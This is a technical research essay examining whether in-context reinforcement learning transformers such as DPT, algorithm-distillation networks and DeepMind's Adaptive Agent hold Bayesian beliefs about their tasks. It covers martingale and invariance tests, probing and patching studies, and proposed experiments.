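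The martingale test has a more serious problem for DPT′, because even a perfectly trained network would fail it. Suppose that arm 2 is known to pay half the time, and that arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. An ideal DPT′ picks arm 1 half the time. But because it learned rewards only from best arms, it simulates pulls of arm 1 as if that arm were good, with a payout probability of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Its probability that arm 1 is best then averages 0.68 after a simulated pull of arm 1 and stays at 0.5 after a pull of arm 2, so overall it rises from 0.5 to an average of 0.59.

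GDPT learns from ordinary pulls and so avoids this problem, which makes its results more informative. It may have a milder version of the problem in Gaussian bandits. Lee and colleagues' Thompson sampler assumes a bell-shaped prior over the arms' means, although the true means are uniform. If GDPT learned its actions from a similar sampler, its actions and reward predictions would follow different priors, and the martingale property would fail slightly even after ideal training. In the Bernoulli setting, the natural prior for the sampler is uniform, which matches the true prior, so a mismatch is less likely to explain the rejections there.

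### How large is the departure?

A p-value of $10^{-300}$ mostly reflects how strong the evidence is that the violation isn't zero, rather than how large the violation is. Suppose that sorting raises the probability of one arm by half a percentage point on average, and that the change varies between contexts with a standard deviation of five points. With 5,000 contexts, the average change is seven standard errors from zero and the p-value is about $10^{-12}$, yet the change would be hard to notice in the agent's behaviour. The test can also miss a large violation. If sorting raised the probability by 20 points in half the contexts and lowered it by 20 in the other half, the average change would be zero.

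A direct measure of size is the total variation distance between the network's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

If one agent chooses between two arms with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation distance between their choices is 0.1. Chen and colleagues plotted this distance together with regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, both when it collected its own context and when it received a fixed one. With fixed contexts, DPT′ also came close, but the distance stayed above zero for both variants. For the ordinary DPT in Gaussian bandits, the plots show a gap in both regret and distance.

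Regret can be low even when the distance is large, because some mistakes barely reduce reward. If two arms have mean rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, an agent that prefers the worse one loses only 0.01 per pull on average, however far its probabilities are from the posterior. Matching the regret of Thompson sampling is therefore weak evidence of posterior sampling. A positive distance is also inconclusive if the comparison sampler has the wrong prior, because even an exact posterior sampler with the correct prior would differ from it.

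When decoding a belief, the size of the network's deviations from the posterior matters more than whether a statistical test rejects an exact match. A network whose probabilities are usually within two percentage points of the posterior has a useful approximate belief, and a probe trained to predict the posterior could still succeed. If the typical error is twenty points, the posterior may be the wrong target for the probe.

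### A distorted belief or a distorted readout?

All these tests examine action probabilities. The distortion could be in the network's representation of the task, or it could arise later, when the network turns that representation into an action.

Imagine a network that tracks the evidence for bandit A against bandit B perfectly but underuses it at the output, so that each pull in favour of A only doubles the odds of choosing arm 1 when it should quadruple them. After one payout on arm 1, this network chooses arm 1 with probability 0.67 instead of 0.80. If its reward predictions are correct, its action probability after one more imagined pull of arm 1 averages

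$$0.68 \times 0.80 + 0.32 \times 0.50 = 0.70.$$

It therefore fails the martingale test, although a probe could recover the exact posterior from its activations.

Invariance can also fail at the readout. Chen and colleagues read the action at the last context token, which also contains the last reward. After sorting, that reward is the highest in the context. If it has even a small direct effect on the output, the action probabilities shift although the accumulated evidence stays the same.

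To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can train a probe on ordinary contexts to predict each arm's posterior mean, then apply it to pairs of original and sorted contexts. If the decoded means shift with the action probabilities, the distortion probably arises at or before the layer the probe reads. If the means don't change, the output stage is more likely the cause. This test may be difficult because the probe would have to detect shifts as small as those in the output.

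Passing the tests would not show that the encoded belief is a Bayesian posterior either, because a network that ignored its context and always chose each arm with probability one fifth would satisfy both properties.

### Giving the transformer a belief

Another way to approach the question is to supply a belief and see whether it helps. *Heuristic Transformer* does this in two stages. First, a variational autoencoder learns to compress a context into a distribution over a short vector $m$. An encoder reads the transitions $\eta$ and outputs the distribution $q(m \mid \eta)$, and a decoder uses $m$ to predict the reward of each transition. Training maximises

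$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \eta)}\big[\ln p(r \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \eta)\,\|\,p(m)\big),$$

where the first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalises beliefs that stray far from the prior $p(m)$. In Dark Room, $m$ has ten numbers. In the second stage, a transformer receives the query state, $m$ and the same context, and learns to predict the optimal action as a DPT does. The belief covers only rewards, not dynamics, and it is a learned approximation to a posterior.

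The Heuristic Transformer collected more reward than a DPT in Dark Room and Miniworld. The gap was largest in a 40 × 40 version of Dark Room, where the Heuristic Transformer improved steadily and the DPT hardly improved. In a five-armed bandit, the Heuristic Transformer did only slightly better than the DPT. The researchers also trained both models on four simulated robots, using data from a mixture of two expert algorithms.

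| Robot | DPT | Heuristic Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,620 | 1,712 | 6% |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | 3,565 | 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,879 | 1,968 | 5% |
| Swimmer | 123.5 | 133.0 | 8% |

The robot results count against the view that the DPT lacked a proper belief and the autoencoder supplied one. Each robot has one fixed set of dynamics and rewards, so there is no uncertainty about the task for a belief to resolve, as *Heuristic Transformer* points out. The average return still rose in all four cases, although the gain for Hopper was much smaller than the standard deviation of about 315. Something other than better task inference probably contributed, such as the additional parameters or the extra training on rewards.

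The autoencoder also adds no information about the current task at test time, because it reads the same context as the transformer, but it can make the information in that context easier to use. A DPT might represent the likely goals quite well, but in a form that its later layers turn into actions less reliably than they would a ready-made vector at the start of the sequence.

In one comparison in the paper, the researchers left out the autoencoder and trained a transformer to predict rewards as well as actions, so that it might form its own belief. It did worse in Dark Room than the version with the separate belief. This suggests that predicting rewards does not by itself account for the whole gain, though the result may depend on how they weighted the two objectives.

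To find out whether the belief was missing, an experimenter would have to examine the DPT's activations. They could use a probe to predict the autoencoder's $m$ from the activations of an ordinary DPT on held-out tasks, with the same probe on the raw context as a baseline. In the 40 × 40 Dark Room, the experimenter should score contexts with and without a reward separately, because 88% of the training contexts contain no reward and even a perfect belief would score poorly on those.

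## Do algorithm-distillation transformers recognise the task or learn it?

An AD transformer is trained to predict another learner's next action, including its mistakes, whereas a DPT is trained to predict optimal actions. The correct prediction for an AD transformer therefore depends on both the task and how much of it the learner had mastered by then, and a probe has to distinguish the two.

The learning histories that Laskin and colleagues used run from an agent's first random steps until it acts nearly optimally. The transformer $P_\theta$ minimises

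$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \ln P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is history $n$ up to the previous step and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation. A whole history is too long for the transformer, so each training example is a window of consecutive steps that starts at a random point and covers several episodes. Laskin and colleagues argue that accurate prediction requires the network to infer both the learner's current policy and its next improvement, so it should keep improving when it generates its own history on a new task.

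### The 2022 results

The source learner for bandits was UCB, which always pulls the arm with the highest score. An arm's score is its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as that arm is pulled more. The source learner for the gridworlds was A3C, in which many copies of an agent, called actors, explore in parallel and train one shared policy. Laskin and colleagues used 100 actors and collected 2,000 histories. For Watermaze, a 3D pool where the agent has to find a hidden platform from camera images, they collected 4,000 histories from DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning.

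The main comparison for algorithm distillation was expert distillation, which uses the same transformer and the same multi-episode windows but trains only on data from agents that had already mastered their tasks. RL², trained for a billion steps in the gridworlds and Watermaze, provided a rough upper bound.

| Environment | Hidden from the agent | AD | Expert distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 10 arms | which arms pay | learns reliably | better than random guessing |
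| Dark Room, 9 × 9 | goal square | matches RL² | flat or declining |
| Dark Room Hard, 17 × 17 | goal square, which pays only once | matches RL² | flat or declining |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 | key square and door square | matches RL² | slight improvement |
| Watermaze | platform position | within 13% of RL² | flat or declining |

Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure of expert distillation to its training data. An expert never has to search, so the network has no examples of what to do when it doesn't know where the goal is. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent starts each episode on a random square, sometimes next to the key, which would explain the slight improvement there.

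Bayes' rule suggests a second reason. An expert's steps are evidence of where the goal is, but at test time the network chooses the steps itself. If it still treats them as evidence, it can assign a high probability to a goal without any support from the environment.

In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with episodes from a source learner at different stages of its training, from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation improved slightly on the policy in its context and then stayed at that level. AD improved every policy until it was close to optimal, and it got there faster when the starting policy was better. But a better policy also visits the goal more often, so the faster improvement could come from clearer evidence about the goal.

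### Are the tasks too similar?

None of the gridworld results require AD to have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, a research proposal by Víctor Levoso Fernández, mentions that Sam Marks suspects an AD agent with no idea what to do just imitates an incompetent learner. In Dark Room, it would be enough for the agent to walk to the square where a reward occurred if its window contains one, and otherwise to wander around like an untrained agent. Such an agent would get better from one episode to the next and could reach goals that never occurred in training, without estimating a value or updating a policy.

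The objection also applies to the harder environments. Dark Key-to-Door requires the agent to remember two squares and their order. Watermaze has infinitely many possible platform positions, and the agent has to recognise places from images, which makes perception much harder. But once the agent has found the platform, it only has to go back there.

One reply is that these experiments could hardly have shown anything more general. If actions had random effects, a learner would need many attempts to estimate what each one does, and a context window of a few episodes would lose the earliest attempts before the learner had enough data. The tasks therefore had to be solvable from one or two good episodes. This explains why they are so simple, but it does not answer the objection. Another reply is that a transformer trained to imitate a learner may well be able to simulate a crude learning algorithm.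 That is plausible, but success in Dark Room is no evidence for it if two simple rules would do equally well.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a language model can use examples. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a mapping that was not in pretraining. In experiments on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, recognition alone gave useful accuracy but did not improve with more examples or larger models. Task learning appeared as the models got larger and improved with more examples. For an AD agent, recognition would mean using the context window to identify which task in the family it faces, and learning would mean running an update rule that also works outside the family.

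The bandit experiment is the best evidence that AD learns such a rule. In 95% of the training bandits, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms, and at test time this was reversed. AD did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits, while RL² generalised less well. RL² was trained to maximise reward on the training bandits, which gave it an incentive to neglect the even arms. UCB tries every arm regardless of which arms tend to be rewarded, and AD seems to have copied this behaviour.

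But bandits with good even arms made up 5% of the training data, so they were rare but not new. A recogniser would start with odds of 19 to 1 against them. If each pull changed the odds by a factor of four, as in the family of bandits A and B, three favourable pulls would overcome those odds. The experiment shows that AD explores without relying heavily on its prior, but it doesn't show that AD could learn a task outside its family. A Dark Room agent that learned in context to find a key and open a door would be much stronger evidence of that.

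### What can an agent know before its first reward?

In the 9 × 9 room, the ideal belief barely changes until the agent finds the goal. At the start, the goal is equally likely to be on any of the 81 squares, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 81 = 6.34$ bits. After the agent has visited 20 empty squares, 61 candidates remain, the uncertainty is 5.93 bits, and the best guess has a 1 in 61 chance of being right. The first reward reduces the uncertainty to zero.

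An episode that covers 20 new squares has about a 25% chance of finding the goal. On average it provides

$$\frac{20}{81}\times 6.34 + \frac{61}{81}\times 0.41 = 1.87 \text{ bits},$$

and more than four fifths of that comes from the episodes that succeed. A goal probe should therefore do little better than chance on contexts without a reward and could be perfect on contexts with one.

The window also limits the information available to the agent. A window of two episodes can rule out at most 40 squares, so without a reward the uncertainty can't fall below $\log_2 41 = 5.36$ bits. When an episode drops out of the window, any squares that only that episode ruled out become candidates again.

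Before the first reward, it makes more sense to probe for which of the 81 squares the agent has visited, with a yes-or-no label for each. If a probe can read these labels more accurately from the trained network's query token than from an untrained network's, the trained network is collecting the evidence that an ideal belief requires. If the agent also uses that evidence in its behaviour, it should avoid squares it has already found empty, whereas a faithful imitation of an untrained A3C actor would keep revisiting them.

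### Does perfect imitation require a belief?

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, whose main subject is a version of AD with compressed memory, derive what an ideally trained AD network would output. If $x_t$ is the full history up to the current observation, $M$ is a task and $\phi$ is the source algorithm, the ideal policy is

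$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

They conclude that AD performs posterior sampling, first inferring the task and then acting as the source algorithm would in it.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Ma and colleagues define the source algorithm as a function from the history to action probabilities. Such an algorithm acts in the same way after the same history whatever the task is, so $P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M)$ equals $\phi(a_t \mid x_t)$. The posterior probabilities sum to 1, and the whole expression reduces to

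$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \phi(a_t \mid x_t).$$

A perfect copy of UCB, for example, needs each arm's average reward and number of pulls. It doesn't need to infer which bandit it is playing, although a probe could often identify the bandit from those averages.

Wu and colleagues describe what such a network has to track more generally, by dividing an interactive learner into a state, a rule for updating it and a rule for choosing actions. The state may be a posterior, but it may also be reward statistics or value estimates. They prove that a transformer can approximate any sufficiently regular learner of this kind over a fixed number of steps, and in their experiments transformers learned to execute three such algorithms. For an AD network, the source algorithm's own state is therefore at least as natural a target for a probe as the task.

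The posterior matters again when the source learner had information that the network doesn't receive. In the experiments by Laskin and colleagues, the network's context window leaves out earlier episodes. Each history also records only one of A3C's 100 actors, although that actor's policy benefits from what the other 99 found. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of histories from a single actor, which cut 2,000 episodes per task to 200.

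Suppose an actor has never received a reward but starts heading for the top right corner because another actor found the goal there. To predict its next step, the network has to infer the goal from the actor's route. The terms $P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M)$ then differ between tasks, and a belief about the task improves the predictions. This also helps to explain why AD learns faster than the algorithm it imitates. In the training data, actors improve sooner than they could from the experience in the window alone. The network can match that pace only by making better use of the window than the source did, for instance by using what it learned about the task family in training.

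### Separating the goal from the learner's progress

With an incomplete window $w$, the network doesn't know how far the source learner had progressed. If $k$ stands for that progress, the ideal prediction averages over both unknowns:

$$\pi^*(a \mid w) = \sum_{M}\sum_{k} p(M, k \mid w)\; p(a \mid w, M, k).$$

Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, and the source learner takes the best move with probability $k$ and otherwise picks one of the five actions at random. An early learner with $k = 0.1$ moves right with probability 0.28, and a late one with $k = 0.9$ with probability 0.92. If the goal is on the left instead, these probabilities fall to 0.18 and 0.02. The change in the goal's position therefore affects the late learner's probability of moving right nine times as much as the early learner's. A network could ignore the goal almost entirely and still predict the early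 learner's actions nearly as well.

This explains a common complaint about AD. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), these networks tend to reproduce the source algorithm's suboptimal behaviour. The paper's remedy is to have the network also learn a model of the environment's dynamics in context, because the source's inefficiency doesn't affect how the environment responds. If the dynamics differ between tasks, this second objective would also encourage the network to represent the task separately from the learner's progress.

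A standard AD network has no such objective, and its training data mix the two variables. Late windows contain more rewards and straighter routes, so the goal is easier to decode from them. Goals close to the centre are also easier to find, so the learner probably masters them sooner. A goal probe could therefore rely on the learner's skill and predict a goal at the distance typical for that skill.

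A crossed design removes most of this overlap by combining every goal with every level of skill. In Dark Room, the experimenter could collect 25 windows for each of the 320 combinations of 80 goals and four skill levels. The number of training episodes would be a poor measure of skill, for the reason just given. The share of the best possible total reward is a fairer measure than the total itself. If the agent can stay on the goal and collect a reward at every step, it can get up to 20 per episode when the goal is next to the centre but only 13 when it is in a corner. Every window should contain at least one reward, so that an ideal observer could identify the goal. It should also end at the start of a new episode, when the agent is always in the centre and its current square reveals nothing about the goal.

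The experimenter then fits a goal probe on three levels of skill and tests it on the fourth, and fits a skill probe on some goals and tests it on the others. If both probes transfer, the network represents goal and skill in a way that lets a fixed probe read either one regardless of the other. If the goal probe works only at the skill levels it was fitted on, the network may encode little more than its next action. Pairs of goals such as two squares and four squares to the right of the centre help test this, because the best first move is the same for both, so that move alone can't distinguish them.

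Patching would test whether the network uses the information the probes decode. If it does, replacing the part of the activation that the goal probe reads should change only the agent's direction, and replacing the part that the skill probe reads should change only how decisive the agent is.

Changing the order of the episodes is a simpler manipulation. *XLand-100B* (2024), which introduces a large dataset for training such agents, stresses that an AD context needs several episodes in order of increasing return, whereas a DPT can use transitions in any order. Shuffling whole episodes in Dark Room leaves the evidence about the goal unchanged but disrupts the apparent improvement from one episode to the next, so an AD network may be right to change its predictions. The invariance test that Chen and colleagues applied to DPTs would therefore be misleading for AD unless it were applied to the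 decoded goal rather than the actions.

### The nearest evidence from activations

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a probing study of AD transformers. *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability* proposed reproducing the method in small environments to find out what the networks compute, but it contains no results. The closest thing in the original paper is attention maps from five trained networks, which show attention spread over several past episodes. The maps show where information could come from, but not what the network extracts.

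*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* comes closer, because its transformer predicts the actions of goal-directed agents. The agents moved on a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. Each subgoal was a pair of colours to visit, and each of the 16 training tasks was a sequence of three subgoals. The data contained no rewards, so the network could infer a subgoal only from the agent's behaviour and regularities in the sequences.

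The linear probes put more probability on the correct subgoal as the agent's moves revealed where it was going, which is how a belief should behave. The first steps towards one subgoal often fit another, so the probes' accuracy of about 50% (with four subgoals) is hard to judge without knowing the highest accuracy possible. Accuracy declined after 100,000 training steps only close to the output layer, where the network may keep just what it needs for the next action.

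The researchers also trained a linear controller for each subgoal, which modified the activations at a chosen layer. By switching controllers in the right order, they made the network complete a sequence of six subgoals, twice as long as any in training. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from there to the last layer. Longer training generally made the controllers more effective, so their weaker effect near the output doesn't mean that the network lost its representation of subgoals. Because the researchers trained the controllers to produce the right behaviour, their success shows that the network can be steered towards a subgoal, but not that it normally uses the direction found by the probe.

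This study covers only half of the problem for AD, because its network was trained on experts, as in expert distillation, and had no learner's progress to infer. The network also identified the goal from routes rather than rewards, and an AD network could do the same with its source learner's routes. A goal probe on an AD network therefore needs contexts with swapped rewards as well as a crossed design.

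### When do separate task representations form?

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, followed a small transformer during training and found that recognition and learning can work together. Each input had 16 numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of four of them plus noise. There were four possible non-overlapping groups of four, and the weights were new in every sequence. The network could recognise the group, because it came from a fixed set, but it had to learn the weights from the examples. A network that identifies the group has four weights to estimate instead of 16.

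Early in training, the activations for all four groups were mixed. The first group then separated from the others in the fifth of twelve layers, and the remaining three separated later. Each separation coincided with a drop in the error, as the network switched from using all 16 inputs to using only the relevant four. The inputs had the same distribution for every group, so superficial differences between the inputs can't explain the separation.

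The separation is visible in two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, but a patching experiment also supports it. Han and colleagues replaced one group's activations in layer 5 with the average activation for another group. When only the first group had separated, swaps among the other three did little harm, while swaps between them and the first group sharply increased the error. At the end of training, every swap between different groups increased the error.

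In one case in the same study, no clear separation formed. A transformer trained on a mixture of linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (piecewise linear) and quadratic regression did well on the first three, but its activations for them overlapped heavily. When Han and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time, they found that these three tasks depended on many of the same heads. They explain the overlap by arguing that one algorithm solves all three tasks, so the transformer does not need to distinguish them.

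Dark Room probably resembles this second case, because every goal requires the same procedure of finding the rewarded square and walking to it. An AD network would therefore gain little from forming 81 separate clusters. It could instead represent the goal as a pair of smoothly varying coordinates, so a plot without clusters would not show that it fails to represent the goal. This is another reason to fit a regression onto column and row.

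The number of training tasks also matters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with different numbers of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of a Bayesian estimator that considers only the training tasks possible, and the transformer couldn't solve new ones. With many more tasks, it departed from that estimator and could solve new tasks. For small transformers, the threshold was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks. (The paper calls such a network non-Bayesian, but like a DPT that reaches held-out goals, it may still be close to Bayesian under a broader prior.)

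Laskin and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour when they varied the number of training tasks in Dark Key-to-Door, which has $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks.

| Training tasks | Result on test tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | no in-context learning |
| 37, 75 or 151 | some improvement over 300 episodes, poor performance overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | best performance |

The thresholds for one task family don't apply to others. Ma and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the 81 goals in Dark Room (about 73) and report that AD generalises to the unseen ones. A goal in a room has only two coordinates, and nearby goals call for similar actions, so a few dozen examples may be enough to cover the family.

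Probes could show how the networks trained on few tasks fail. If such a network only recognises tasks, then when the goal is at a new position, say (7, 2), a regression probe might return the nearest training goal, say (6, 3), and the agent would walk there. If the probe returns (7, 2) and the agent still goes elsewhere, the network represents the new goal but can't act on it.

The answer may also depend on when training stops. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during the pretraining of language models, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) warns that the in-context ability of AD networks can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on what its weights have memorised. The answer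 could therefore differ between two checkpoints of the same AD network, even if both perform well on the training tasks.

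## What is known about task beliefs in large adaptive agents?

In Dark Room, a pair of coordinates identifies the task. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) adapts to tasks that differ in layout, goal and dynamics, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* estimates that there are at least $10^{40}$ of them. AdA receives a description of each task with some parts blanked out, so what it has to infer is still easy to specify.

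### What AdA is told

A single-player task combines a world with a game. The world fixes the terrain, the objects and the starting positions. The game consists of a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules. AdA earns reward on every frame in which the goal is satisfied.

A production rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being within a metre of a black cube. When the condition is met, the objects in it disappear and the objects listed in the rule appear. To generate a training task, the researchers sampled a goal and then added one to four rules the agent must trigger in sequence to create the objects it needs. They also added distractor objects and dead-end rules, which can use up an essential object and make the task unsolvable.

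At every step, AdA receives the goal, its last action and reward, the time left, the number of trials left and a list of the rules. The environment hides random parts of this list in one of three ways.

| Hidden part | What AdA still receives | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A whole rule | the fact that the rule exists | the condition and the objects it creates |
| An object | every rule, with a numbered blank in place of that object | the object's shape and colour |
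| A condition's predicate | the objects in the condition, with a numbered blank for the relation | whether the objects must touch, be near each other, and so on |

These blanks are good targets for a probe because the simulator provides the correct value for each one. There are four shapes and three colours, so a hidden object carries at most 3.6 bits. A hidden rule has on the order of a thousand possible conditions, not counting what it creates, so separate probes for the relation and for each object would be more practical than one label per rule. The goal and the visible rules are poor targets because they are part of the input at every step, so decoding them would not show that the agent had inferred anything.

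AdA's activations may contain no information about hidden rules about objects that it never needs, because it isn't trained to predict which objects will appear. It learns to choose actions and to predict its rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead.

### Improvement over repeated trials

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks with combinations of goal and rules that did not occur in training. They compared its reward in the last trial with that of a version fine-tuned on those tasks. AdA improved with more trials on more than 80% of the tasks, especially when it had two trials instead of one.

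The information that AdA used from earlier trials may not have been about the rules. The layout also stays the same across trials, so AdA can improve by remembering where the objects are. Comparing its improvement on the same task with the rules hidden and with them visible would help to separate learning the rules from remembering the layout. The researchers wrote several such pairs of tasks by hand. If AdA improved just as much when it could read the rules, most of its improvement would have to come from something other than learning them.

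These pairs belong to a set of 30 single-player tasks that the paper calls "probe tasks". Here, "probe" refers to testing an agent's abilities purely through its behaviour. The paper, including its appendices, does not decode AdA's activations.

A hundred people also played the 30 tasks, after 23 practice tasks. People remember earlier attempts, so each played a given task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. The median score rose with the number of trials for both AdA and people, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people did. Some players reported lag, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the absolute scores. People could also solve a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that requires pushing two objects together with a third. Similar rates of improvement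 are weak evidence of similar beliefs, because an agent that learned the layout quickly and the rules slowly could improve at the same rate as one that did the reverse.

In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. With one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and finds either the solution or the dead end. With more trials, it collects the right objects and combines them more efficiently, and with eight it does almost as well as the fine-tuned agent.

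The paper describes this behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". However, AdA could succeed without any belief about combinations it hasn't tried, by trying combinations more or less at random, remembering which one produced the cube, and repeating it. Its behaviour before the first success would be more informative. If AdA has a belief over the possible rules, it should repeat failed combinations less often than an agent that picks at random.

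Another result gives some reason to doubt that AdA plans its exploration around such a belief. Information about the rules is more useful in the first of eight trials than in a single trial, because the agent can use it in later trials. AdA receives the number of remaining trials, but it scored almost the same in the first trial either way. The researchers suggest that exploring more might not help in these tasks, or that training discouraged it by counting the reward from every trial and discounting later rewards.

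### Learning from a demonstration

A fine-tuned teacher also controlled the first trial in some tests, while AdA received the observations as usual and then took over. AdA's median score was higher than without the demonstration for every number of trials, but stayed below the teacher's. AdA had never trained on demonstrations of this kind.

When the solution required one or two rules, AdA often triggered the right ones immediately. In one of these tasks it had to bring two objects of the same colour together, and it got a perfect score after the demonstration. When the solution required three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and continued to explore.

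This could be rule inference, but AdA could also be recalling a route. Demonstrations helped in a task with no production rules, where the agent only has to find a pyramid on a plateau. In another task without rules, AdA tended to walk to a black cube on the left when its goal was a yellow cube on the right. A human demonstration corrected this. AdA already had the goal as input, so the demonstration can't have helped by revealing it.

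Demonstrations also helped AdA less in a crowded world where it knocked objects out of their demonstrated positions. An agent that had learned which objects to combine should cope with a moved object, so AdA may have remembered only the demonstrated route. But displaced objects are also harder to pick up and carry, which could explain the result. Deliberately moving objects to places that are just as easy to reach would test whether AdA remembers which objects to combine or only the route.

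### What the earlier XLand agent represents

Some evidence comes from the activations of AdA's predecessor. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in the first version of the same 3D world, which had no production rules. Its recurrent network, an LSTM, receives the camera image and information about any object the agent is holding. The goal enters separately, through a module that turns it into a vector. An attention module uses this vector to select from the LSTM's output. A goal can offer several options, each a set of relations that must all hold.

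They analysed the outputs of these three modules with a Kohonen network, a map of 900 cells in which each cell represents a typical activation and neighbouring cells represent similar ones. They fitted one map per module, without labels, to activations from 180,000 moments of play. To test a yes-or-no property, such as whether the agent was holding an object, they calculated the share of moments in each cell that had the property and predicted "yes" for every cell where that share exceeded a threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "yes" moments and on "no" moments, so guessing gives 0.5. They counted a property as present in a module if balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

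By this criterion, the LSTM and the attention module represented whether the agent was holding an object and whether it was early in the episode. The goal module represented the number of options in the goal, but the attention module did not. No module represented the truth of all the relations in the goal, including those for options the agent wasn't pursuing. For four properties, decoding from a single cell of a map gave a balanced accuracy above 0.75.

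The agent received its goal as an input, so none of this is evidence that it inferred its task from experience. When Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, the agent did almost as well as it did with the new goal and a reset memory. This suggests that it followed whichever goal it was currently receiving and had no old belief about the goal to overcome.

The agent also represented whether its goal was currently satisfied. This is more interesting because the agent received no rewards as input and had to compare the scene with the goal. But the LSTM was also trained to predict which of the goal's relations were true, which put much of the necessary information into the network. Whether the goal is satisfied is also a fact about the current scene, whereas a hidden rule in AdA's tasks may leave no visible sign until the agent triggers it, so the agent has to remember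 what happened earlier.

### Open versions of the environment

*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reproduces XLand's system of goals and rules in a fast gridworld with open benchmarks of about a million tasks. *XLand-100B* describes each of these tasks as a tree with the goal at the root and the rules at the other nodes, so an experimenter can take exact probe labels from the tree.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) probes transformer agents in this gridworld. The agents have a memory of past activations, as AdA does, but they receive neither the goal nor the rules. One group learned only from a reward given at the end of a successful episode. Another group also learned to output a short description of their situation, including their position, the goal, the current subgoal and what they were carrying.

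At 40 points during training, they measured how much the activations helped a probe compress two labels, whether the target was visible and which subgoal the agent had reached. In agents with the extra training, compression of both labels improved steadily. In agents trained on reward alone, the activations did not come to encode either variable.

This doesn't show that the more successful agents inferred their rules. The subgoal was part of the description they learned to produce, so it is unsurprising that a probe could decode it. Each agent also appears to have trained on a single set of rules. If so, the network could store the rules in its weights and would only have to track its progress through a fixed plan.

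The failure of the reward-only agents is also hard to interpret. They learned little on many of the harder tasks, and an agent that never completes a sequence of subgoals gains little from representing its place in one. But the result counts against assuming that a transformer that faces hidden rules and has a long memory will automatically make its task easy to decode. Nasir and colleagues also compared the activations after the memory with the encoding of the current observation alone, which helps show what the memory adds. A probe for a hidden rule would need the same comparison.

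### A probe for a hidden rule

Two ideas from AdA's hand-written tasks would make a good probing experiment. One task has three spheres, and picking up the right one creates the goal object. Each trial lasts ten seconds, so the agent can reach only one sphere. Four other tasks have the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, but the rules themselves differ, so the agent can't tell the tasks apart at the start.

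The experimenter could combine the two by placing a black, a purple and a yellow sphere in three fixed places and hiding a single rule that states which colour creates the goal object. Three possible rules and six arrangements of the spheres give 18 tasks. For each arrangement, the three tasks look identical until the rule fires.

A scripted player controls the first two trials and picks up a different sphere in each, in a random order that does not depend on the rule. AdA receives the observations, as it did with the teacher's demonstrations. The experimenter saves AdA's activations at the start of each trial, when the world has just been reset and the current image gives no information about the rule.

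The best possible accuracy is easy to calculate. It is one third before the first trial. After one trial, the rule has fired in a third of the contexts and its colour is certain. In the others, two colours are still possible, so the ceiling is

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

After two trials it is 100%, even if the rule has never fired, because two failures leave only one colour.

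Contexts with two failures are the best test of a belief, because the right sphere is the one the player never touched. The experimenter should fit a linear probe only on contexts in which the rule fired, then test it on contexts with two failures. If the probe has only learned to detect a sphere the player held, it will predict a wrong colour every time. If the probe is nearly always right, the network represents the rule in the same form whether the rule fired or the network inferred it by elimination.

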